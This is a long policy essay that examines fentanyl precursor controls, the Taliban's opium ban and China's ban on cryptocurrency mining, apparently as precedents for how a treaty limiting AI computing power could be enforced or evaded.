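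But enforcement can't be the whole explanation. American police had pursued heroin dealers for decades before fentanyl arrived, and no sudden crackdown in 2013 explains why it arrived then. European countries also ban heroin, yet it remained the main illegal opioid in most of them. Fentanyl saves traffickers the expense of poppy fields and harvests, which would make it attractive even if smuggling were free. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic*, a study of Philadelphia and Tijuana, points out that researchers don't know who in the supply chain adds the fentanyl. If dealers add it after heroin has crossed the border, cheaper smuggling explains less of the change.

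Potency can also rise without a ban. Legal cannabis shops in North America sell extracts far stronger than the herb that dealers used to offer. And it can fall under a ban, as it did when the DEA cut off methamphetamine producers' supply of ingredients in 1995. The drug on the street became much weaker because dealers diluted what they had. The iron law of prohibition is better understood as a tendency for smugglers to carry stronger drugs, and it is a poor guide to what customers get in a shortage. A limit on computing power would create a comparable incentive to get more out of each chip.

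### China controls a whole class

Until 2019, many American dealers and users bought finished fentanyl by post from Chinese sellers. China had banned fentanyl itself and a growing list of related drugs, but chemists kept making new variants that weren't on the list. In May 2019, after American diplomatic pressure, China controlled all fentanyl-type drugs as a class. The law describes a basic chemical structure and the ways someone might modify it, so it covers drugs that nobody has made yet.

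As intended, the class ban largely stopped direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China. Chinese companies sold precursors instead, and Mexican trafficking groups made the drug from them. Annual American deaths from synthetic opioids roughly doubled between 2019 and 2023. The ban probably did not cause this increase, since production in Mexico had begun before it and the pandemic also contributed to the rise in deaths. But stopping shipments of the finished drug did not keep fentanyl from American users, because traffickers could still buy the precursors.

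The volume of lawful trade makes precursors hard to police. INCB runs a system for exporting governments to notify importing ones before a shipment leaves. According to Brookings, INCB monitored more than 34,000 shipments, containing 90,000 tons and 8 billion litres of precursor chemicals, and helped stop several tons of fentanyl precursors from reaching traffickers. But traffickers often switch to chemicals not yet on the international lists.

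A few people may still handle much of this trade. American prosecutors convicted a broker, Javier Algredo Vazquez, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to nearly 19 years in prison. The network he belonged to moved more than 5 million kilograms of chemicals from China to the Jalisco cartel and other Mexican groups in less than four years, according to Service to America Medals, which gives awards to federal employees. Removing him presumably caused the cartel trouble for a while, but a broker needs contacts and false paperwork rather than a factory, so he is much easier to replace than a maker of ephedrine.

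In July 2025 China banned another whole class of opioids, the nitazenes. UNODC (2026) reports that laboratories then detected more orphines, a family of opioids with a different structure. The most common orphine, cychlorphine, is more potent than fentanyl, and ordinary test strips probably won't detect it. By May 2026 ten countries had reported it, and investigators had found it in 78 people who died. The ban may have led traffickers to switch, but it can't account for all of the increase, because cychlorphine had been spreading since 2024, especially in North America.

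UNODC's World Drug Report 2026 counted 755 new psychoactive substances on the world market in 2024, a record according to Health Policy Watch, including 118 that laboratories had identified for the first time. These are substances that people take for their effects but that the main drug treaties did not cover when the drugs first appeared. The figure measures variety rather than use, since a powder that one laboratory found once counts as much as a drug with a million users. Better testing also raises the count. Still, it shows that chemists have many alternatives when a government bans one product.

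### Why American overdose deaths fell

Deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids in the United States rose more than 25-fold over 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade was an important cause of the decline, and that Chinese government actions may have caused the disruption. The team includes Caulkins, Pollack and Reuter, whose earlier work found little benefit from tougher enforcement, so they were not obviously inclined to credit it here.

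Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, recounts that the average purity of fentanyl powder rose to about 25 percent in 2023 and fell to about 11 percent by the end of 2024. Reports of fentanyl seizures fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, though the police were under heavy political pressure to find the drug. Caulkins and Reuter, in *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*, add that counterfeit pills contained less fentanyl. Reddit users began to complain of a "drought" in July 2023, so often that moderators temporarily banned the subject.

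Evidence from Canada suggests that the fentanyl shortage began in China. Canadian groups make much of their own fentanyl, so a dispute between Mexican cartels or a crackdown at the Mexican border should not have affected them. Yet opioid deaths in Canada also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, and some dealers there replaced fentanyl with related drugs. Mexican and Canadian producers both relied on chemicals from China. According to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, the DEA's 2025 threat assessment also reported signs that Mexican cartels were struggling to obtain some precursors and that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling them abroad.

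Deaths had already been falling for several months when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate against drugs in November 2023. China then warned chemical companies and took down online advertisements for precursors. These measures may have prolonged a shortage, but something else must have started it. Chinese sellers might have grown cautious earlier, for example when American prosecutors first charged Chinese companies over fentanyl precursors in June 2023, but nobody has shown that they did.

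Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, dispute that the shortage explains the national decline in overdose deaths. They took the same purity figures from a DEA chart and compared them with deaths in each region. If purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen while purity was rising.

| Region | Change in monthly death rate while purity rose from 12.8% to 25.8% (July 2022 to September 2023) | Change while purity fell from 24.7% to 11.2% (October 2023 to September 2024) |
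|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Deaths rose with purity only in the West. In the later period, deaths and purity fell together, but this may be a coincidence, since many things were changing as the pandemic receded. To show how such correlations can mislead, Dasgupta and colleagues compared overdose deaths with inflation and found a correlation of 0.63, higher than the 0.37 between deaths and purity in the *Science* paper.

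They also distrust the purity figures. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA temporarily concentrated its testing on seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what dealers sell on the street. That could have created part of the 2023 peak and of the fall that followed. The samples were also spread unevenly across the country. Of those tested in 2023, 44 percent came from the South and only 14 percent from the West.

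These are serious objections to the purity data but weaker evidence against a shortage. Dasgupta and colleagues formally tested the relationship by removing the long-term trend from both series and checking whether the remaining monthly variation matched. This guards against coincidences such as the one with inflation, but a shortage that developed over a year would appear mainly in the trend they removed. Each regional test also had only 12 or 15 months of data, so it could easily have missed a real relationship.

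Urine tests from a methadone clinic in Chicago provide evidence that doesn't depend on police seizures. Giangrande and Swartz (2026), in *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, analysed samples from 339 people who entered treatment between 2023 and 2025. Among those who tested positive for fentanyl, concentrations were about 54 percent lower in 2024 than in 2023, and 72 percent lower in 2025. Morphine, which the body produces from heroin, stayed level. If patients had simply been taking fewer drugs, morphine should have fallen too. This is one clinic, where the average patient was 57 and nearly everyone snorted opioids, so the results may not hold nationally.

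Other explanations concern the users. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* (Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, treats deaths as the product of three numbers: how many people are at risk, how often they overdose, and how likely an overdose is to kill. The number at risk had been shrinking for years, partly because doctors prescribed fewer opioids and partly because so many users had died. The paper estimates that if this number had stayed at its 2016 level, about 110,000 more people would have died by the end of 2023. The spread of fentanyl hid the effect of this decline by making drug use far more dangerous. Once fentanyl had replaced nearly all the heroin, few heroin users were left to switch, so the danger stopped growing. That would help explain why deaths fell earlier in the East, where fentanyl arrived first.

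The calculation ends in 2023, so it can't show what caused the fall in deaths afterwards. A slowly shrinking user population is also unlikely to explain a drop of more than a third in 18 months. Reuter doubts that demand fell much, because fentanyl did not get cheaper, as EMS1 reports. But demand could have fallen a lot without lowering the price if supply fell too, since a smaller supply pushes the price up.

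Naloxone saves lives by reversing opioid overdoses, and health departments have given out far more of it in recent years. But it works only after someone has overdosed, and it would not make fentanyl weaker. In Canada, ambulance calls and hospital admissions for opioid poisoning fell along with deaths, which suggests that people were overdosing less often. Treatment with methadone or buprenorphine can prevent overdoses, but only about a quarter of the Americans who could benefit from such medicines receive them, according to Dowell and colleagues. Users have also protected themselves by taking smaller amounts and by smoking fentanyl instead of injecting it. Dasgupta told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that such behaviour means deaths do not simply follow the drug supply.

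A shortage probably contributed to the fall in overdose deaths, since the clinic data, the complaints on Reddit and the events in Canada don't share the flaws of the DEA's purity figures. Nobody yet knows how many of the lives saved were due to the shortage, and the evidence that China caused it is weaker than the evidence that it happened. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* points out that weaker fentanyl doesn't prove dealers had less to sell in total, because they could have sold as many bags as before with less of the drug in each.

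Brookings cites urine tests of people with drug problems, in which fentanyl concentrations reached a low in late 2024 and returned to earlier levels by late 2025, though with large differences between regions. Traffickers have been looking for new sources of chemicals, and Mexican groups have reportedly recruited chemistry students to help make the drugs. But opioid deaths kept falling, from 53,772 in 2024 to a provisional 39,931 in 2025, according to Giangrande and Swartz. The 2025 figure will rise as more death records come in. If fentanyl did regain its strength while deaths continued to fall, the later part of the decline must have had a cause other than a shortage.

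## Afghanistan's opium ban: a steep fall in visible production

Unlike fentanyl, opium requires farmland. Poppies grow in open fields for months, and at harvest workers cut each pod by hand to collect its gum. The gum dries into opium, the raw material of heroin. Afghanistan used to grow about 80 percent of the world's supply, according to i24NEWS's *Afghan poppy cultivation more than quadruples despite Taliban ban* (2026). In April 2022, seven months after the Taliban took power, their leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada, banned the production, sale and use of all drugs.

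By the next harvest, Afghan farmers had stopped growing poppy on roughly nine-tenths or more of their poppy fields. According to *How Much Opium Did Afghans Harvest in 2023 After the Taliban Ban?* (Byrd, 2023), no other government has come so close to eliminating a major drug crop within a year. Cultivation stayed low for three harvests. It quadrupled in 2026 but was still less than a fifth of its pre-ban level.

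### The survey figures

UNODC estimates the crop every year. The ban first affected the 2023 harvest, because the Taliban let farmers finish gathering the crop already in the ground.

| Harvest | Area (hectares) | Opium produced (tons) | Price per kilogram | Farmers' sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 | $160–220 | over $1 billion |
| 2023 | 10,800 | about 330 | $263–362 | just over $100 million |
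| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 | about $780 | $260 million |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 | $570 | $134 million |
| 2026 | 43,300 | just under 1,500 | about $500 | $525 million |

Most of the figures up to 2025 appear in UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025). The prices are less consistent, because those for 2022 and 2023 are May prices in Kandahar and Nangarhar, while later prices are national averages. The 2022 and 2023 prices come from *The Taliban Drug Ban* (2024) by SIGAR, the American government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. The 2024 price is calculated from the 27 percent fall reported in The Star's *Opium farming in Afghanistan shrank by a fifth in 2025* (2025). Before the ban, a kilogram of opium usually cost less than $100.

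Farmers' opium sales in 2026 came to about $350 per kilogram produced, well below the average price. Three-quarters of the poppy fields were in the north-east, where opium is cheaper.

### Sampling fields or counting them all

Alcis, a British mapping company, makes its own estimates of Afghan poppy cultivation from satellite images. It works with David Mansfield, a researcher who has studied Afghan opium for more than 25 years. In 2022 its estimate and UNODC's were only 6 percent apart. For 2023 Alcis first reported 31,088 hectares and later revised this to 22,693, still twice UNODC's figure. For 2024 it found 7,382 hectares, a fall of 67 percent, while UNODC found a rise of 19 percent.

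UNODC and Alcis measure the crop differently. UNODC examines images of a sample of the farmland in provinces where it expects a lot of poppy, and scales up the result. Elsewhere it looks at places where field reports suggest farmers are growing poppy. Its images covered 17 percent of arable land in 2023. Alcis runs machine-learning software on repeated images of all the country's farmland.

Sampling works badly when a crop survives in only a few places. Suppose poppy remains in two of a province's 100 valleys, and surveyors check 17 valleys chosen at random. They will miss both poppy valleys about seven times in ten. If they include one, scaling up will produce an estimate of about six poppy valleys in the province instead of two.

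USIP's *Understanding the Implications of the Taliban's Opium Ban in Afghanistan*, also by Byrd, therefore concludes that the ban tightened in its second year and that the increase UNODC reported was spurious. Full coverage is the better method in principle, but Alcis's figures have been unstable too. Alcis revised its 2023 estimate for the north-eastern province of Badakhshan from 15,388 hectares to 6,795. UNODC and Alcis agree much more closely on the size of the initial collapse than on what happened in any one province afterwards.

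Both methods can also miss fields that officials destroy early in the season. The Taliban reported eradicating more than 4,000 hectares in 2025, but 87 percent of that happened before UNODC's satellite images were taken, so the survey didn't count those fields. UNODC could not verify the Taliban's figure.

### Why most farmers obeyed

The United States spent nearly $9 billion fighting Afghan opium between 2002 and 2021, and SIGAR found that no programme had produced a lasting reduction. The Americans relied on warlords who were deeply involved in the drug trade, and Afghan police, politicians and militias all profited from it. Destroying poppy fields also drove farmers to turn to the Taliban for protection. By 2022 the Taliban were the government, and no rebel force of similar strength could offer farmers the same protection.

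The Taliban also made their threats before farmers planted. Byrd, drawing on Mansfield's research, reports that pressure and threats persuaded most farmers not to sow poppy in the autumn of 2022. Eradication accounted for only a small part of the decline. Preventing planting spared the Taliban much of the hardest work, since farmers are likely to resist more violently when a crop is nearly ready to harvest.

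Visible fields made the threats more credible, because a local official could see whether a farmer had obeyed. (A large data centre is also visible from above, but an observer can't see what it is computing.) The risk of losing the crop can't fully explain why farmers complied. In 2025 a hectare of poppy in Helmand, formerly the main growing province, brought in about $17,000, while a hectare of wheat brought in about $800. On revenue alone, poppy would pay better unless officials destroyed more than 95 percent of it. Poppy also takes much more labour and exposes the farmer to punishment, so it would stop being worthwhile at a lower rate of destruction, but the temptation to plant is still very large.

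Many bigger landowners had another reason to accept the ban. It raised the value of the opium they had stored from 2022 and earlier harvests. A farmer in Kandahar with 100 kilograms in store had about $16,000 worth of opium in May 2022. When prices peaked at over $1,100 a kilogram in December 2023, the same amount could have sold for about $110,000. Alcis estimated that people in Afghanistan held as much as 16,567 tons, more than two and a half years of output at the 2022 rate. The Taliban did not confiscate these stocks, which helped them keep the support of southern landowners.

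A compute treaty that stopped the production of new AI chips could also make existing ones more valuable. Their owners might then support the treaty, but they would have more to gain from selling chips illegally.

Resistance was strongest where farmers had little land and no opium in store. Large protests broke out in Badakhshan in April and May 2024, and the Taliban shot two protesters dead. Local politics also affected enforcement, which in 2023 was stricter in Herat and the north-west than in parts of Kandahar, the Taliban's heartland.

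### Who lost and who gained

The ban mainly hurt small farmers, labourers and sharecroppers, who work someone else's land for part of the harvest. Few of them had opium to sell at the new prices. Nationally, wheat replaced nearly all the poppy in 2023, but a family with a small plot can't live on wheat. SIGAR reports that families ate less, put off medical care, sold land and took children out of school. In a UNODC survey of three northern provinces, more than four in five households had not fully replaced their lost poppy income. Mohammad Dawood, a 28-year-old in Balkh who still obeys the ban, told i24NEWS that on a bad day he earns a fortieth of what poppy once paid, and that his children are malnourished.

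Severe droughts, cuts in foreign aid and the return of about 4 million people from neighbouring countries have also contributed to this hardship. Pakistan closed its border in late 2025, which hurt farmers who had switched to cotton. Families had depended on poppy income to get through bad years, so these shocks made its loss harder to bear.

Traders gained from the ban, and so did landowners with large stocks of opium. United Nations sanctions monitors reported in July 2024 that senior Taliban members were still profiting from the opium trade. The ban on growing poppy therefore moved a good deal of money from poor farmers to people who already had opium.

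### Heroin prices and new suppliers

Afghanistan once supplied 95 percent of Europe's heroin, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Afghan opium cultivation falls by another 20 per cent*. Traffickers could draw on stocks for a while, so the ban took time to affect users. KabulNow (2026) reports UNODC's finding that in 12 important markets for Afghan heroin, the price of a pure gram rose from around $250 in 2023 to almost $500 in 2024, as purity fell. UNODC also sees early signs that heroin is becoming scarcer in Europe.

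The price of heroin rose far more than the cost of its ingredients. By UNODC's figures, making one kilogram of export-quality heroin takes roughly 9 to 13 kilograms of opium, so even a $700 increase in the price of a kilogram of opium adds less than $10 to the cost of a gram of heroin. Earlier swings in opium prices had little effect on heroin prices in London. The larger increase this time suggests that traffickers were running short, or that their other costs rise with the value of the drugs they carry. Price data from a dozen markets over one year are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

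Myanmar overtook Afghanistan as the largest known source of illicit opium. Its poppy area grew from 45,200 to 53,100 hectares in 2025, according to World Border Security Congress' *Myanmar's opium cultivation reaches ten-year peak*. High prices probably encouraged planting, but Myanmar's civil war was already pushing farmers towards poppy before the Taliban's ban. Myanmar produces about 1,000 tons of opium a year, so it replaced only a small part of the lost Afghan production.

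Some cultivation moved across the border. Afghanistan Analysts Network's *The Fourth Year of the Opium Ban* describes farmers from southern Afghanistan moving to Pakistan's Balochistan province to grow poppy. The province appears to have become a major growing area, though Pakistan's government denies that production is widespread, according to Ariana News' *Afghanistan opium ban shifts cultivation to Pakistan and Iran, experts warn* (2026). In two countries near Afghanistan, officials destroyed 13,200 hectares of poppy in 2023, up from 5,868 the year before. They may have found more because they searched harder. UNODC's regular poppy surveys cover Afghanistan, Myanmar and Mexico but not Pakistan or Iran, so the world's total crop has probably fallen by less than the surveyed crop.

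Methamphetamine is another possible substitute. Mansfield says Afghan producers make it largely from ephedra, a wild mountain shrub, but UNODC thinks they rely more on medicines and bulk chemicals. The Taliban banned ephedra in December 2021 and closed the main market in the south-west. Alcis counted 125 laboratories around this market in March 2021 and none by September 2022. Producers then scattered into the mountains.

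Methamphetamine prices in Afghanistan began to fall sharply in late 2024, and seizures in and around the country rose, so supply has probably grown. UNODC can't tell whether the extra methamphetamine comes from Afghan laboratories or from abroad. Large-scale Afghan production began years before the opium ban, so the ban may have encouraged the trade but did not create it.

### How two earlier bans ended

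The Taliban had issued several decrees against poppy in the 1990s, with little or no effect, before imposing a stricter ban in July 2000. The area under poppy fell from 81,983 hectares to 7,598 in a year, helped by a severe drought and high wheat prices. Few farmers kept stocks that could gain value, because opium sold for as little as $30 a kilogram at the 2000 harvest and families needed the cash. According to SIGAR, the ban impoverished farmers and reduced political support for the Taliban shortly before the American invasion in 2001. Farmers planted about 74,000 hectares for the 2002 harvest. The government fell before the ban's second year, so nobody can know whether it could have sustained the ban.

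In 1971, under American pressure and with a promise of about $35 million in aid, the Turkish government announced that farmers would have to stop growing poppy after the 1972 harvest. The ban was unpopular, and in 1974 a newly elected government lifted it and licensed farmers to grow poppy for medicine, but forbade them to cut the pods for opium. Farmers had to sell the dried pods whole, as "poppy straw", to a state agency, and factories extracted the morphine. Straw is bulky and hard for a small illegal laboratory to process, and inspectors can see cuts in a pod. Very little of the Turkish crop is known to have reached traffickers since.

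Licensing would be much harder in Afghanistan than it was in Turkey, which had a functioning government that could inspect farms and pay for the crop. Afghanistan's 2022 crop was also too large for the medical market. At a morphine content of about 10 percent, its 6,200 tons of opium contained around 620 tons of morphine, more than three times what the world's licensed factories made in 2023. Even with licensing, most farmers would have needed another crop, and traffickers could have outbid the state for the opium.

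### Poppy returns in 2026

Byrd warned in 2023 that poppy bans in Afghanistan become harder to maintain after the first year, as families use up their savings and other ways of coping. A provincial ban in Nangarhar in the 2000s held for a couple of years before farmers returned to poppy. The national ban held longer before cultivation rose sharply. In 2026, 16 of 34 provinces grew at least 100 hectares of poppy, up from 11 in 2025. In *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026), farmers described debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops.

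Farmers have also become better at hiding poppy. They plant small patches among wheat or behind walls and stagger their sowing and harvests. In Helmand, growers concealed more than 90 percent of poppy fields, according to the Persian-language news site Afghan Paper (2026). If satellites miss many of these patches, the true increase is larger than the survey shows.

The Taliban dispute the survey. They claim the real area was about half the UN estimate, i24NEWS reports, while their interior ministry put cultivation close to zero, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026). Yet the Taliban also reported destroying 22,000 hectares of poppy in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Afghanistan's Opium Output Climbs Nearly Fivefold Despite Taliban Ban* (2026). If that figure is right and most of the destruction came before the satellite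 images, as in 2025, farmers must have planted more than 60,000 hectares. It would also mean the Taliban had not simply given up on the ban.

UNODC considers it too early to say whether the increase is temporary, according to ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026). Opium still costs more than five times what it did before the ban, and UNODC estimated that stocks might last only until the end of 2026. Once landowners have sold their stocks, they will no longer profit from the ban, and a shortage could push prices up again. Most farmers sow poppy in October and November, so satellite images from the spring of 2027 should show how many risked planting it.

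## China's ban on cryptocurrency mining: a ban on a use of computers

In Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, miners around the world use computers to compete at guessing the answer to a numerical puzzle. About every ten minutes, one of them succeeds and earns 3.125 new bitcoins, worth roughly $200,000 in mid-2026. A miner's income depends on its hashrate, the number of guesses its machines make per second. Most miners use specialised chips that can do nothing else, and run them day and night wherever electricity is cheap.

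China was the centre of cryptocurrency mining when it banned the practice in 2021. People could still own the machines, and factories could still make and sell them. That makes the ban the closest precedent for a treaty that forbids certain uses of AI chips but not the chips themselves. Unlike Afghan poppy fields, the mining operations were hidden inside ordinary-looking buildings. Mining is not in itself a crime in China, so officials rely mainly on closures, power cuts and financial penalties. Prosecutors get involved when miners also commit crimes such as money laundering or bribery.

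### The closures of 2021

In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining and trading. Provinces with many mines acted within weeks. In June, Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. In a September notice, the state planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission, or NDRC) and ten other bodies banned new mines nationwide and told provinces to phase out existing ones. Power generators could no longer supply miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), and new projects could not get public money or loans.

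Bitcoin's worldwide hashrate fell to 57 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 57 billion billion guesses a second, on 27 June 2021. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes how it climbed back to 194 EH/s by late December, almost its level before the ban, because miners had moved their machines abroad. The American share of world mining rose from 22 percent in June to 35 percent in August. Kazakhstan's share reached 18 percent, but the country then ran short of electricity, raised taxes on miners and began cracking down on unregistered ones.

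The Chinese government wanted to save energy and protect its financial system, so it gained when miners moved abroad. A treaty meant to limit mining worldwide would have achieved almost nothing if miners had moved in the same way. A compute treaty would likewise push AI computing into non-member countries unless nearly every country with enough electricity joined.

### A share that fell to zero and came back

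Nobody can count mining machines directly, so the best-known estimates rely on data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the winnings. Almost all miners join one, because a single modern machine would take about 70 years, on average, to win alone. The pool's operator can see the internet address each miner connects from, which gives a rough location. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance collects country totals from a few pools and treats them as a sample of the whole industry.

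By these figures, China's share was already falling sharply before the crackdown, from three-quarters in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021 (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). It dropped to zero in July and August 2021, jumped to 22 percent in September, and was 21 percent the following January.

Neither the zero nor the sudden jump is believable. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could find or build so many hidden sites in a month. They thought it more likely that many had kept mining through virtual private networks (VPNs), which made their machines appear to be in other countries. VPN use would also explain why the data put 3 percent of world mining in Germany and 2 percent in Ireland, where the researchers knew of no significant mines. Routing traffic through a distant country slows it down, and a miner whose answer arrives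 late earns nothing, so miners had good reason to switch back to relays inside China as the fear of raids faded.

The real drop in Chinese mining was therefore smaller than the recorded one, but still large. The world total, which can be measured without knowing where miners are, fell by more than half.

### The revival and the raids of 2025

Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, tries to account for false locations by combining pool data with information on trade in mining machines and on the software they run (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked China third in the world in late 2025, with 14 percent of mining, or about 145 EH/s. Before the ban, China's open industry had reached no more than about 90 EH/s. Newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity, so the hidden industry probably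 used less power than the open one had.

Sales figures also point to a revival. Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, earned 30.3 percent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8 percent in 2022, according to a Reuters report republished by GulfBase (2025). Bitcoin's price was at a record high in October 2025. A miner in Xinjiang, in the north-west, told Reuters that much of the power generated there could not be sent elsewhere. Some local governments that were short of money had also built more data centres than they could fill.

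On 28 November 2025 China's central bank met the police, the courts and other agencies to plan action against cryptocurrency trading, according to the People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading* (2025). About two weeks later, miners in Xinjiang began switching off their machines. Jack Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan, estimated that at least 400,000 machines had stopped and that the global hash rate had fallen by 100 EH/s in a day. Harper's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (2025) reports a similar figure from industry sources. But TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the loss at about 20 EH/s, based on what individual pools were reporting.

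The lower figure is more plausible. Analysts usually estimate the world's hashrate from how often miners find a block, which happens about 144 times a day, and luck alone typically moves a daily estimate by about 8 percent. Kong's figure of 100 EH/s was a fall of that size. Hashrate Index's estimate for China fell by only 25 EH/s between late 2025 and March 2026, even though the price of Bitcoin was also falling.

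By mid-2026 China's share of global Bitcoin mining had fallen to 12.2 percent, or about 115 EH/s. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) attributes the decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. Bitcoin had also lost half its value since October, which led miners in many countries to switch off older machines. But American mining grew by 7 percent over the year while China's shrank by 8 percent, so enforcement probably had some effect.

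The government has also started to restrict mining hardware. In late 2025, the manufacturer Canaan told Reuters that making and selling mining machines in China was still legal. In February 2026, eight central agencies issued a notice that bars manufacturers from selling the machines inside the country, according to a translation in MEXC's *Multiple ministries issued a notice on further preventing and handling risks* (2026). The notice also repeats the order to close existing mines, more than four years after the first such order. The sales ban does not affect machines that miners already own, so it may take years to have an effect.

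### How officials found mines

Mining machines draw nearly the same power at every hour, which is unusual for shops, farms and most factories. The 2021 notice required local officials to search industrial parks for mines disguised as data centres and to check new applications for electricity supply.

Telecoms regulators also looked for miners by comparing internet traffic with lists of known pool addresses, because every machine has to keep in touch with its pool. In the eastern province of Jiangsu, about a fifth of the mining addresses that the regulator traced in 2021 belonged to public bodies, universities and companies. Hackers had probably hijacked some of their computers. Miners can evade this method by encrypting their traffic and sending it through a relay that is not on the list.

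Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for tip-offs in May 2021. Officials also learned of mines through lawsuits. Chinese courts treat mining contracts as void, so a miner whose business partner cheats can at best recover the original payment. After one such case, a Beijing court alerted Sichuan's planning agency to the mines involved, and officials there had them demolished.

Shanghai made data centre operators responsible for their customers' mining. In 2022 the city's economy and information technology commission told operators to check their sites for mining, stop any they found and sign a pledge not to take part. Those who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. A compute treaty could require the same of cloud companies, which rent out computing power, but the pledge would work only if someone checked that the companies kept it.

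Miners could face severe penalty prices for electricity. The national notice added 0.30 yuan to each kilowatt-hour that existing mines used while they closed down. Inner Mongolia charged an extra 1 yuan and Sichuan an extra 2, on top of the 0.6 to 0.8 yuan that businesses normally paid. At mid-2026 prices, an efficient machine earns about 0.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour, so either province's surcharge would exceed its income. Mining was more profitable in 2021, but even then the surcharges would have made it hard to compete with miners abroad.

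These penalties affect only miners whom officials have identified and who buy metered power. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, miners who kept operating after the ban tended to run small, scattered sites and to use electricity from outside the public grid, such as from a local power plant. Larger operations may have survived in Xinjiang, which covers a sixth of China. *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) cites claims from people in the industry that brokers were sending sizeable batches of machines there, but its publisher, TheMinerMag, could not confirm these claims or the rumours of police raids.

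### Officials who protected mines

Before the ban, local governments tried to attract miners, some with tax breaks and cheap power, because mines brought investment and bought electricity that might otherwise have been wasted. The central government then relied on the same local governments to close the mines.

The best-documented case is that of Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in the southern province of Jiangxi. From 2017 he arranged subsidies and power for Jiumu Group Genesis Technology, which at one point ran more than 160,000 mining machines, according to VOI's *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison For Illegal Operations*. Shen reported in the South China Morning Post that the machines used a tenth of the city's electricity. To hide this, Xiao had departments falsify statistical reports and reclassify the power use. The company posed as a big-data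 and cloud-computing business, and The Informer Post reports that Xiao told it to "put up a performance".

The party's discipline commission expelled Xiao from office in 2021 and accused him of supporting mining that did not conform with "national industrial policy", the South China Morning Post reported. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison. The life sentence was for bribery, though headlines often linked it to Bitcoin. He had taken bribes since 2008, worth more than 125 million yuan ($17.4 million) according to Caixin Global (2023). He received six years on a separate charge of abuse of power, which covered his support for miners (Prensa Latina, 2023).

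A mine that size would be hard to miss in accurate electricity records, but Xiao could hide it because he controlled the departments that kept the records. National authorities reporting under a compute treaty would also depend partly on local figures, and a city that had attracted a large AI data centre would have much more to lose than Fuzhou did. Inspectors could guard against false figures by getting power data directly from the grid company, or by visiting without the city's help.

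The central government tried to change local officials' incentives. Under the 2021 notice, blocking new mines counts towards a local government's score for saving energy. In November of that year the NDRC said it would focus next on large clusters of mines and state-owned organisations, according to Forkast. But the scoring can backfire, because an official who discovers an old mine may prefer to close it quietly or ignore it rather than report a failure. It also doesn't relieve the shortage of money that led some local governments to fill empty data centres with miners.

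Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s in the next quarterly update. Philpot explains that the state itself runs most of the country's mines, using power that the grid can't deliver to anyone else, while police go after private miners who strain the supply to homes.

### Electricity theft in Malaysia

Mining is legal in Malaysia if the miner pays for the power, but many miners steal it by running a cable around the meter, often in a rented shop or house. The energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) to such theft since 2020. Investigators had identified 13,827 premises, so the average loss was about $80,000 per premises.

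Stealing power makes the mining operations easier to find, because Tenaga, the utility, can compare the power leaving a local substation with what customers there pay for. A large gap means someone is stealing. The utility also keeps a database of suspect owners and tenants, and joins the police and other agencies in raids. But raiders often find machines and nobody to arrest, because the machines need no staff and the tenant may have used a false name.

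Tenaga has a strong reason to look for miners because it loses money when they steal electricity. A power plant in Xinjiang with electricity it can't sell has a reason to ignore them, since a miner may be the only buyer. A utility also can't detect miners who pay by comparing the electricity it supplies with the electricity it bills. The Malaysian figures therefore give little indication of how many paying miners a utility would find, and their count of thieves is a minimum because it includes only those who were caught.

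### How training differs from mining

Mining machines work independently, so an owner can split twenty of them between a barn and a basement a thousand kilometres apart and earn as much as if they were all in one hall. Chips that train a large AI model have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together and link them with very fast cables. Training across distant sites is possible but harder. Police might miss thousands of small mines but would have a much better chance of finding one site with tens of thousands of AI chips.

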